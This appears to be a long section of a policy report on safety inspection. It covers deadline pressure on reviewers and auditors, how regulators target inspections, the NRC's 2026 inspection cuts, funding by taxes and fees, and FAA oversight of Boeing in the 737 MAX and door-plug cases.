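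In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined whether review deadlines affected drug safety. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they had approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004, so they could see how the timing changed when deadlines were introduced. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the FDA approved many drugs "right up against the deadline". The trade magazine MM&M reports that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline since 1993 later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs.

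Relias Media's *News Briefs* reports that drugs that missed the deadline did better. They should have done at least as badly if the problems arose only because difficult drugs take longer to review and would have caused more problems under any timetable. The extra time may have helped reviewers resolve their doubts about those drugs. But the researchers could not assign deadlines at random, so the drugs may instead have differed in some way that the comparison didn't capture.

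The percentages also represent small numbers of drugs, about 14 with problems in the first group and six or seven in the second, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result a lot. In a letter to the same journal, FDA staff argued that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the difference was not statistically significant in the agency's own data. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and replied that the association remained. A later paper led by Carpenter, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems, but it isn't an independent replication.

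According to Psychiatric Times, the authors wanted the FDA to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines, arguing that this would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. Their comparison doesn't test that proposal, because it compares drugs by when the FDA approved them, not by how many reviewers worked on them.

### Audits with an earlier filing date

In the early 2000s the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, required larger listed companies to publish their annual reports sooner. The deadline fell from 90 days after the end of the financial year to 75, and later to 60 for the largest companies. An outside auditor must check the accounts before they are published.

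Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that the quality of reported earnings fell after a rule shortened companies' deadlines, which they interpret as a sign of worse audits. The decline appeared only where the new deadline left fewer days between the end of the year and the audit report. Companies whose auditors already finished early are a useful comparison, because they faced the same rule without losing any time. The effect was larger for the smaller companies covered by the rule, and larger for the first change of deadline than for the second.

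Earnings quality is an indirect measure, since a company's managers prepare the accounts and they also had less time. New requirements for checking companies' internal controls added to auditors' work at about the same time. *Unexpected Consequences* studied companies whose deadlines had not changed and found that they suffered too if their auditor had many clients whose deadlines had. A regulator that speeds up one group of approvals could similarly take staff away from sites under no schedule pressure.

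Companies sometimes announce their earnings before the audit is complete, which can also affect what auditors report. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* describes an experiment with audit partners and senior managers. Those who faced an early announcement tended to adopt the goals of the company's management and were less likely to recommend corrections. The effect disappeared when the board's audit committee was actively involved in accounting questions and kept in touch with the auditors.

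The participants judged a hypothetical case, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real audits. But it suggests that an auditor may accept the client's explanation even when she has seen the problem and has time to write it up. An announced restart date for a reactor could have the same effect on an inspector, because a finding that would have been a routine correction a week earlier would now make the company break a public promise.

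### Faults that inspectors rarely see

People can also miss faults without a deadline, because they have learned to expect nothing. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen, a task modelled on checking luggage at an airport:

| Share of images containing a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
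| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When the tools were rare, the volunteers gave up sooner because most of their searches had ended with nothing to find. The tools were no harder to see. In some of the misses, the volunteers may have simply pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer.

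Slips are a less convincing explanation when trained professionals miss things. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted known cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they viewed the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

Restaurant violations are too common for this effect to be strong, but inspectors' expectations still seem to matter. Ibanez and Toffel found that each violation an inspector cited at one establishment led to 1.7% more at the next, though the influence faded over the following visits. Inspectors cited about 8% more violations after visiting an establishment that had become clearly worse since its last inspection, while a clear improvement made no detectable difference. After a bad visit, they cited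 more violations at the next establishment in about the same time, perhaps because they were more alert or because the last manager had put them in a bad mood.

This is a problem for regulators of well-run industries. An inspector who visits good plants all year gets little practice at finding serious faults, and she may be most likely to overlook one where everyone trusts the operator. Airports address this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. A safety regulator could do something similar by planting a few false entries in the maintenance records its inspectors review, with the operator's agreement and a reliable way to remove them afterwards.

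### How far this applies to mines, aircraft and reactors

The percentages from these studies probably don't apply to nuclear plants. A restaurant inspector works alone, visits several places a day and may not return for months. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can go back the next morning, so the end of a shift should have less effect on what she reports. Several people also review a serious violation at a reactor before the regulator issues it. Their review may correct one inspector's leniency, but it can't catch a fault that she never wrote down.

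The behaviour itself seems more likely to carry over to safety inspectors, because they work under similar constraints. Offshore inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico, for example, depended on helicopter schedules. Inspection forms can also let an inspector finish without a finding, as with the "too wet" entries at Upper Big Branch and the "not observable" answers in the virtual inspections at United. Some of those answers were surely correct, but they are also the quickest to give.

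The violations that restaurant inspectors left unreported at the end of a shift were mainly minor. Similar omissions could matter more in a complex plant, where small findings can be early signs of a serious fault. At Davis-Besse, the rust in the air filters and the slight loss of water were each minor, but together they pointed to the hole in the reactor head.

The work in the patent and drug studies is closer to licensing than to site inspection. A reviewer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reads an application, asks questions and decides whether the answers are good enough, much as a patent examiner does. The NRC's new fixed deadlines and fee caps also resemble the FDA's arrangement. But a reviewer who can pause the deadline by asking for more information may send hasty questions, just as the patent examiners issued hasty rejections. A reviewer who can't pause it is more likely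 to accept an answer that she would otherwise have queried.

There is much less direct evidence from high-hazard industries. Inspectors in the federal bridge study who took less time also found less, but they chose their own pace. The evidence from 2026 is mostly audits and testimony, such as the inspector general's report on the FAA's overloaded United office and Commissioner Marzano's warning to senators about schedule pressure at the NRC. These show that staff are short of time or that an experienced official is worried, but they don't compare what the same inspector finds with more and with less time.

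Staff surveys could help, since inspectors know when they have cut a visit short. But inspectors have reasons to exaggerate the pressure if they want more colleagues, or to play it down if they fear for their jobs, and they can't report faults they failed to notice. A regulator could learn more by applying Ibanez and Toffel's method to its own files. It would need the start and end time of each visit, the inspector's other work that day and the time the transport was due to leave. If the same inspector finds less at the same mine when the schedule is tight, the regulator can estimate how many findings it is losing and whether they are trivial.

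## Where should scarce inspection hours go?

Better scheduling might raise the number of faults an inspector records by a few per cent, but choosing different workplaces to inspect could matter much more. Johnson, Levine and Toffel used OSHA's inspection lottery to measure what an inspection achieves. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many serious injuries with the same number of inspections at better-chosen workplaces.

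### Choosing workplaces by prediction

OSHA had chosen which workplaces to inspect from those with high injury rates. The researchers instead trained machine-learning models to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have. They also used the lottery results to train models to predict how many of those injuries an inspection would prevent.

Sending inspectors where the models predicted they would prevent the most injuries more than doubled the benefit. Sending them where the models simply predicted the most injuries did nearly as well, and other agencies can use this approach without running an experiment.

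Part of the gain probably comes from choosing workplaces by their number of injuries instead of their injury rate. A workshop with 20 workers and two injuries a year has a rate of 10 per 100 workers, while a factory with 1,000 workers and 60 injuries has a rate of six. A rule based on rates would send inspectors to the workshop. But if a visit reduces injuries by 9%, it prevents about 0.2 injuries a year at the workshop and more than five at the factory.

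Better targeting might make up for most of the loss of inspectors. OSHA plans 27% fewer inspections in 2027 than in 2025. If half of its inspections were programmed before the cut, as in 2024, and the whole cut falls on those, OSHA would keep about 46% of them. Doubling the effect of each remaining programmed inspection would restore their total benefit to about 92% of its previous level. This estimate is optimistic, because the programmed inspections outside the study may have less room for improvement.

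The models also predict only what employers record as injuries. Silica dust in a foundry causes disease years later, so it hardly affects this year's log. Disasters are too rare to train a model on, so regulators of reactors and dams have to rely on engineering analysis of how a site could fail. That analysis works only for failures someone has thought of. The Edenville dam failed at its embankment after engineers had worried for years about its spillways.

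### When employers supply the data

Suppose two foundries each have 20 serious injuries a year. One records all 20 and the other records eight. If OSHA visits every foundry that reports more than ten, it visits only the honest one. The visit may lead that foundry to keep even fuller records, so it ranks higher again next year. Once employers understand the rule, they can easily avoid an inspection by leaving injuries out of the log.

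Reported injuries at very large plants jumped after OSHA's record-keeping fines of the late 1980s, which suggests that the plants' earlier records had left out more than half of the injuries. The predictions of a model trained on such records partly reflect how honestly employers report. OSHA could reduce this problem by also using compensation claims and by treating a missing report as a reason to visit.

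The NRC has tried to stop penalising operators for reporting problems they find themselves. It grades findings by colour, from green (least serious) through white and yellow to red. Since early 2026, white findings that operators identify themselves no longer count towards closer oversight of their plants, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. Inspectors still follow up each one. Operators now have less reason to avoid looking for problems, but a plant that finds many of its own may no longer get the extra oversight it needs.

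### Why some visits should be random

Suppose a targeting formula rates 10,000 workplaces as low risk and the agency sends inspectors to 100 of them at random. If they find serious faults at five, about 500 of the 10,000 probably have them. The margin of error is wide (roughly 160 to 1,130), but an agency that never visits these workplaces has no estimate. Its next formula will also be worse, because the agency will have inspection results only from places it already suspected.

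Random visits can also deter sites that score well and would otherwise expect no inspector. But with 100 visits among 10,000 workplaces, each has only a 1% chance of a visit. If a company could save $10,000 by skipping maintenance, the fine would have to exceed $1 million to deter it, even if inspectors caught every violation. At OSHA's scale, random visits are therefore more useful for measurement than for deterrence, unless the penalties are very large.

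Random visits can achieve much less than targeted ones, as in Gujarat. Reserving perhaps 5% or 10% of programmed visits for random selection would keep most of the benefit of targeting. A nuclear regulator visits every plant anyway, so it can instead randomly select some of the pumps or records that its inspectors check.

### Fixed intervals and missed quotas

Visiting every site at a fixed interval wastes hours on well-run sites, but it can catch slow-growing faults where nobody suspects them, and it doesn't depend on the operator's own figures. It also makes a shortage of inspections easier to see. The Labor Department's inspector general could estimate that MSHA had missed 1,589 mine inspections only because the law specifies how many each mine should get.

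US law requires sites that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste to be inspected at least every two years. An April 2026 audit found that the Environmental Protection Agency's hazardous-waste inspection programme had missed a quota. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) reported a red rating for completion of the NRC's baseline programme, which he attributed to the government shutdown.

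An agency that only targets risk has no inspection quota to miss. If it loses a fifth of its inspectors, it visits fewer sites and can still truthfully claim to have inspected the most dangerous ones. But a quota can encourage staff to count poor inspections as complete, as the FAA office that oversees United did with virtual inspections.

| How the regulator chooses | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
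|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Slow-growing faults at sites nobody suspects | Faults that appear and cause harm between visits |
| Random selection | How common faults are across all sites | Most of the worst sites, if they are few |
| Risk-based targeting | Known hazards and repeat offenders | New kinds of fault and sites that under-report |
| Complaints | Hazards that workers see between visits | Hidden faults and sites where workers are afraid |

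### Complaints from workers

Workers are on site every day, so they can lead an inspector to a fault she would have been unlikely to find alone. They are less help with faults they can't see, such as the bad welds inside PG&E's pipeline. A lack of complaints also doesn't show that a site is safe, because workers may be afraid to complain. Massey, for example, intimidated miners who might have spoken up.

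An inspector who arrives the day after a complaint and asks about one particular machine may reveal who complained. Unless the danger is immediate, she can protect the worker by checking the machine during a broader visit. Regulators can also ask workers directly whether they feel free to raise concerns. The NRC does this, but Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* now lists as optional an in-depth yearly review of obstacles to the free flow of information. Resident inspectors are still supposed to watch for such obstacles in their daily work.

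### Surprise visits, residents and management reviews

A surprise visit lets an inspector see an ordinary working day, while an announced visit gives her the right documents and access to people who can explain them. She needs that help more when checking a design calculation than when looking for an unguarded machine. Under NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), operators learn the subject of an engineering inspection 90 to 120 days ahead. A company can't easily hide a flawed design in that time, and if it finds and fixes the flaw, the notice has been useful.

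Operators get similar notice of cybersecurity inspections. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors request general information 120 days before they arrive and ask about the devices they have selected eight weeks before. An operator could fix those devices and neglect the others. Selecting a few more on arrival would take little extra effort and make the results more representative of the whole plant.

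A resident inspector can check a plant without arranging a visit, and is more likely than a visiting inspector to notice that a pump sounds different from last week. But residents may get used to a plant's bad habits, and they can't be experts in everything. The residents at Davis-Besse saw several signs of the leak but had no training on boric acid. Visiting specialists could have supplied that knowledge, although they see a plant only during their visits.

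Inspectors also have to divide their time between equipment and management. Checking equipment can uncover a stuck valve. Reviewing the operator's maintenance system or safety case can show why nobody noticed the valve and whether others are likely to stick. Such a review covers more of the plant per hour but relies on records, and PG&E's auditors accepted records that described the wrong pipe. An inspector can guard against this by checking a few entries against the equipment they describe.

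### The NRC's 2026 cut

The NRC reconsidered most of these choices in its latest revision of the baseline programme, a response to the ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed the largest change since the programme began in 2000. King, the NRC's executive director for operations, gave these yearly hours for a typical plant with two reactors:

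| Area | Before | Proposed | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Performance figures, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

Some of this 38% cut had already happened. NRC procedures set a minimum and a maximum number of samples, such as rooms to check for fire hazards, and inspectors used to aim for a number in between. Since 1 July 2025 they have aimed for the minimum. The revision also lowered some of the minimums. For fire protection, the range fell from 16–24 samples to 12–20, so an inspector who used to check 20 areas may now check 12. If inspectors chose areas at random, the chance of checking a given faulty area would fall by 40%. They choose by risk, so the loss should be smaller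 if they know which areas are dangerous.

King also proposed abolishing five of the resident inspectors' procedures and moving parts of them into others. The five covered flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance, plant modifications and the accuracy of the performance figures operators report. Inspectors would review emergency plans and drills every two years instead of every year, and could do one of the new radiation procedures entirely remotely. They would also spend less time on boric acid corrosion, which ate through the reactor head at Davis-Besse.

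The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with two main changes (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). King had wanted a 175-hour engineering inspection every year to replace a set of inspections averaging 280 hours a year. The Commission decided to hold it every three years, which averages 58 hours a year, 79% less than the inspections it replaces. Morgan Lewis report that the chairman, Nieh, argued that inspectors could sample engineering work through other procedures. King had also wanted to end a team inspection of how operators find and correct their own problems. The Commission kept it, but every three years instead of two and with two inspectors instead of four. Obadina and Siwy put it at 35 hours a year.

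Both changes together bring the total to about 1,160 hours, a cut of about 42%, but NRC (2026) still announced a cut of 38%. Some of the difference may go back into inspections, because Obadina and Siwy describe the lost engineering hours as freed for higher-priority oversight. The agency also announced that inspections could now "focus more on key areas, such as engineering, emergency preparedness, and radiation protection", but on these figures the hours fall by 79% for engineering, 56% for emergency preparedness and 38% for radiation protection.

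### Mock attacks and cybersecurity

The Commission decided on security separately, on 2 April. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that two new procedures will replace eight of the existing 11. The most important change is to force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers try to get past a plant's guards. Federal law requires these exercises at least every three years.

The NRC will still choose the targets and the routes of attack, but an operator may now write the scenario, which the NRC must approve. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC plans to stop running the exercises itself and instead observe one that the operator runs. An operator knows its own weak points better than any inspector, so it could write a very demanding exercise or an easy one. The NRC's control over the targets limits how easy an operator can make the exercise, but it is settled only for the current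 cycle.

The NRC staff also wanted to stop labelling the results of security exercises "effective" or "ineffective", because they thought the labels encouraged a win-or-lose mentality, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The Commission agreed that exercises should be about learning and correcting weaknesses. Guards may learn more without the labels, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether security is getting better or worse.

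Cybersecurity inspections will fall from 27 a year to 19, and each team will have one contractor instead of two. The NRC Office of the Inspector General considered the programme robust, and its auditors noted that eight of the 24 qualified inspectors had less than a year's experience. They also noted that inspectors had identified hundreds of deficiencies since 2022, so the NRC can't defend this cut as it defends its cuts elsewhere, by pointing to inspections that find very little.

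### The argument from plant performance

King's case rests mainly on 25 years of improvement. Accident precursors (events or equipment failures that significantly raise the risk of an accident) fell by about 60%. Unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years. The average yearly number of findings more serious than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. Required inspection hours fell by only 7% over the same 25 years.

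The shutdowns and precursors are good evidence that plants became safer, because a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is watching. The findings are weaker evidence, since they depend on who inspected and for how long. But even a perfect record would come from plants that received about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so the NRC can't infer from it how they will perform with 1,160. King acknowledged that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours are needed, and the drawbacks he listed included missing hidden faults and discovering declining performance later.

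In *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell voted for most of the plan but called its account of past inspection hours somewhat misleading. Baseline inspections had peaked at nearly 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012, and the NRC had already cut them by about 16% from that peak. He also wanted an engineering inspection every year. The engineering inspection programme had begun only in 2023, and the NRC replaced it before carrying out the planned review of whether it worked.

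The sharpest disagreement was over the team inspection. Over the previous ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how operators handle problems, more than under any other. Twelve were white, and none of the twelve came from the team inspection. King saw this as a reason to end the team inspection. Crowell replied that the team's purpose was to judge whether the operator's own system for catching problems worked, and he wanted inspectors from outside the site to make that judgment. Crowell had the better argument, because a sound system prevents white findings and so leaves the team with nothing serious to report.

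Outside critics were more worried about independence. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told CNN that operators' "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems at Fukushima. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant faults that plants had missed, but the employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident. Jeremy Groom, then acting head of the NRC's reactor office, defended the plan in a video to staff, arguing that security, radiation and emergency inspections produce few findings because operators now manage these areas well. That may be true, but operators may manage them well because they expect an inspection.

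### Inspectors who move to licensing

The cut comes to very roughly 45,000 hours a year across the country's 55 plants, or the work of about 50 people if each inspector spends 900 hours a year on inspections. The NRC does not plan to use all of this time for better-targeted inspections. The Commission told staff to train regional inspectors for licensing work "as the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing".

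Each operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. Their own procedures will take 232 fewer hours a year, and they will use some of the time saved to help with engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to do alone. The rest is a reserve for unexpected problems and for gaps at other sites. The plan depends on the resident posts being filled. Aird counted seven resident offices that were less than 90% staffed in 2025, although that was better than in previous years. The residents will also need training for the specialist work.

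Crowell doubted that inspectors and licensing reviewers could do each other's jobs after a short course. He also reminded his colleagues of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Investigators concluded that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running. If the regional specialists move to licensing and fall out of practice at inspection, the NRC will struggle to restore the hours quickly.

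### How to tell whether the cut was safe

A few years without an accident would be weak evidence. Even if serious accidents rose to an average of one a year nationwide, there would still be a 5% chance of three years without any.

Counting findings won't settle it either, because the NRC raised the threshold for recording them at the same time. Public reports now normally list an issue as a finding only if it had an actual effect, such as shutting down the reactor or disabling a safety system. A fault that might later make equipment unreliable counts as minor, although the operator still has to correct it. If the number of findings falls in 2027, the plants may be safer, the inspectors may have had less time, or the new threshold may have excluded more faults. The NRC could separate these explanations by having inspectors also count findings under the old threshold for a few years.

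The pandemic offers a partial test because it disrupted inspections in 2020. The number of findings that NRC inspectors made themselves fell to its lowest point, then rose again as inspections recovered. The number of problems that became apparent without an inspection, for instance when equipment failed, changed much less. This suggests that inspectors missed existing faults during the disruption. Failures did not surge, which is mildly reassuring, but a design fault can stay hidden for many years until an emergency exposes it.

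It would therefore be useful to record how long each fault had existed before someone found it. If inspectors and operators start finding faults that have existed for five years instead of two, detection is getting worse, even if nothing has broken. The NRC could also randomly choose a dozen plants to stay on the old programme for three years while the rest receive fewer inspection hours, then send the old, larger engineering teams to some plants in each group. If the teams found many more long-standing faults at the plants with fewer hours, the cut would have gone too far. With so few plants, the comparison would reveal only large differences.

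These comparisons depend on accurate records of inspection time. King's staff judged procedures partly by their findings per hour, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that staff had not always correctly recorded their time on cybersecurity inspections. If staff recorded too few hours, those inspections looked more productive than they were.

Crowell asked staff to state by the end of 2026 which indicators they would use and what results would count as harm. The Commission's decision did not include that request. It set a review for December 2028 and let staff restore inspections if they see a significant decline in safety. Staff can also make further changes without a Commission vote, and may announce them in notes that the NRC does not always publish, according to Morgan Lewis. Choosing the criteria now would make it harder to explain away a bad result in 2028.

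## Who should carry out inspections, and who should pay?

Nuclear operators pay the NRC for the hours its inspectors spend on their plants, so the 2026 cut in inspections will reduce their bills. At the 2025 rate of about $320 an hour, a typical plant with two reactors will save roughly $275,000 a year. A reactor the size of Davis-Besse produces electricity worth more than twice that in a day. Operators can easily afford their inspectors, so the size of the bill matters less than its terms, which affect whether a regulator can hire and keep specialists. A regulator without enough specialists has to rely on the operator's staff or a private auditor.

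### Taxes, fees and levies

Congress funds OSHA from taxes and sets its budget each year. Operators have no inspection bill to dispute, although they can still lobby for a smaller budget. The main drawback is that funding depends on what is in the news. Congress paid for new mine inspectors only after the disasters of 2006, for example. An agency that doesn't know next year's budget also takes a risk when it hires someone who needs two years of training.

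A user fee moves the cost to the companies. A 2019 law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget this way, apart from a few items such as preparing to regulate new kinds of reactor. Hourly charges bring in part of the money, and most of the rest comes from a flat annual fee, recently about $5 million per operating reactor. The number of reactors fell from 104 to 92 between 2012 and 2022, which would have raised each remaining reactor's share by 13% if the NRC's costs had stayed the same. The 2019 law also caps the annual fee, so a shrinking industry can eventually constrain the NRC's budget.

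The NRC's fees spare taxpayers most of the cost but give the agency little protection from politics. It can't spend the fees freely, because Congress still decides its budget every year. The 2025 government shutdown disrupted its inspections, even though the plants would have paid for them.

Congress funded offshore inspections with a mixture of taxes and fees. For fiscal year 2010, it set an annual inspection fee of $2,000 to $6,000 for each production facility, depending on the number of wells. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, it raised the fee about fivefold, to between $10,500 and $31,500 from 2012, and charged up to $30,500 for each inspection of a drilling rig. At many facilities, even the highest annual fee equaled only 45 to 90 minutes of running costs. Unlike the annual fee, the charge for each rig inspection gives operators a reason to object to extra visits.

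Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation recovers well over 90% of its costs from industry, mainly by charging for its inspectors' time. Parliament made it a separate public corporation in 2014, partly so it could recruit and keep specialists more easily than it had inside the Health and Safety Executive, though ministers still have a say over its pay. The Health and Safety Executive also charges major-hazard sites such as refineries by the hour. Since 2012 it has charged other employers too, initially at £124 an hour, when an inspector finds a serious enough breach of the law. This second charge makes offenders pay, but it gives the agency a financial reason to find breaches and may discourage employers from asking inspectors for advice.

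Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies that pay it the most. The federal thrift supervisor whose abolition Granja and Leuz studied was funded by fees from the banks it regulated. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, provided more than a tenth of the supervisor's income and could have moved to another supervisor by changing its charter. A reactor owner can't choose a different regulator, but an industry may still demand something in return for its money, as when the FDA accepted review deadlines along with drug companies' fees.

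| Source of money | Stability | Independence | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes voted each year | Rises after disasters and shrinks in quiet years | No bill to dispute, but industry can lobby for cuts | Long training is a gamble |
| Fees by the hour | Falls when there is less work | Companies dispute hours, and slow reviews earn more | Can grow with the workload, if the regulator may spend the fees |
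| Flat levy on every site | Steady until sites close | The bill is the same whatever inspectors find | Can pay for trainees and rarely used experts |

A flat levy would probably protect inspections best if legislators fixed it for several years and let the regulator spend it without a yearly vote. Legislators would lose a way to discipline a wasteful regulator, so they would need to review its work regularly. They should also keep the power to raise the levy in an emergency.

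### What higher pay can buy

Starting in 2012, Congress let the Interior Department pay engineers and geologists up to 25% more than the normal federal rate to help it compete with oil companies for them. GAO reported in 2014 that the department still had trouble hiring and keeping them, and attributed this to higher industry pay and slow federal hiring.

An agency gets less trained work from each post when engineers leave early. Suppose an engineer needs two years of training and the agency takes six months to fill an empty post. If engineers stay for 12 years, the agency gets ten years of work from a trained engineer in every 12.5, or 80%. If they leave for industry after five years, it gets three years in every 5.5, or about 55%.

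If new engineers take two years to become useful, an agency pays 12 salaries for ten useful years from an engineer who stays 12 years, and five salaries for three useful years from one who stays five. If higher pay kept engineers for 12 years instead of five, the agency could pay them 39% more without spending more per useful year. Experienced staff would also spend less time training newcomers. However, companies could respond by raising their own offers, and some engineers leave for reasons other than money.

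Better pay may also reduce capture, because an inspector who doesn't expect to need a job in the industry has less reason to please it. But better pay won't help an agency that isn't filling its posts. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act gave the NRC more freedom to hire and pay specialists, but the agency has since replaced only a small share of the people it lost.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

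Aircraft manufacturers employ far more aviation specialists than the FAA does, so the FAA delegates some safety findings to their employees. Under the current system, which dates from 2009, the FAA authorises an organisation inside the company, and the company selects and manages the people in it. These employees can approve some engineering changes, inspect aircraft and, when the FAA allows it, issue the airworthiness certificate that an aircraft needs before delivery.

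Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 people, or one for every 33. One advantage of delegation is that a Boeing engineer who has worked on flight controls for 20 years may spot an error that a newly hired official would miss. But that engineer's pay and career depend on a company that wants the aircraft approved on time.

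Boeing developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a new version of the Airbus A320. It wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots from the older 737 without simulator training, and had agreed to charge Southwest Airlines $1 million less per aircraft if that training proved necessary. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and some of the FAA specialists who needed to know about the change weren't told. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

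Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In 2020, the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee concluded that cost and schedule pressure had compromised safety. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several Boeing employees with FAA authority knew about the test but did not report it to the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

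A larger FAA office might have asked more about MCAS, but it would still have depended on Boeing for the test results. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. More specialists would not have helped if managers had overruled them too.

After the crashes, the FAA began issuing every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Congress also told the FAA to stop companies from interfering with employees who act on the FAA's behalf. Under the resulting rules, Boeing has to report allegations of interference to the FAA.

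### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an exit opening that the airline didn't need. Eight people had minor injuries and the aircraft landed safely. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to four bolts that were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards.

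Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 so that a supplier could repair five rivets next to it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the bolts and called for an inspection after the plug was closed, but nobody created one. The only member of the door team who had opened a plug before was on leave for those two days. The investigators never found out who closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no member of the door team was on duty.

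Boeing's instructions for removal records ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than guidance on when to create a record. Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023 the instructions came up in 16 compliance cases, nine of which Boeing disclosed itself. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrections each time, but the problem kept returning. The NTSB blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's poor training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning had contributed. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

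The FAA had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers to oversee Boeing's production, and only five of the inspectors covered the 737. In the year to September 2023 the FAA carried out 76 audits at Boeing's Renton plant, which led to 68 alleged violations. None of the 68 specifically mentioned the instructions for removing parts, although FAA inspectors told investigators they knew about the history of problems.

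The FAA was still issuing all the certificates for the 737 MAX itself, so delegation doesn't explain why this aircraft got one. The place where the bolts should have been was visible for only a day or so in the middle of production, and insulation hid it by the time of the final inspection. An independent inspector at the end of the line could therefore do little about the fault.

### More than 300 audits of Boeing

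The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) covers the same period and finds that FAA inspectors completed more than 300 audits over three years, when the agency's rules required 54. But final assembly involves more than 2,400 processes for the 737 and more than 4,400 for the 787, and inspectors mostly chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor. They had no complete list of the processes they had already checked.

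Inspectors also rarely audited work outside the day shift from Monday to Friday. Some tasks happened only at other times, and Boeing could change its schedule without telling the inspectors. Workers closed the door plug on the second shift. A few unannounced evening audits would probably have missed that job, but they might have shown how often people did another team's work.

The audits found many violations, but inspectors seldom connected them. At the 737 factory, they recorded 107 violations involving inspection and testing but classified only three as systemic. Boeing had to look for the root cause of a violation only if it was classified as systemic. MSHA had made the same mistake with the dust surveys at Upper Big Branch.

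The neglected records of suppliers' first inspections would have been particularly useful. When a supplier starts making a part, it is supposed to measure one of the first examples against the design and correct the process until the part passes. Only one of the seven sections of the 787's fuselage had a complete inspection of this kind, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it built. The FAA manager responsible for the 787 didn't know that the inspections were missing. Checking seven records would have taken very little inspection capacity, but FAA rules didn't require it.

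The auditors also found that the FAA was slow to investigate pressure on Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Of 34 allegations, it had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. An investigation that takes a year does little to protect an employee who reports being pressured to approve an aircraft that week.

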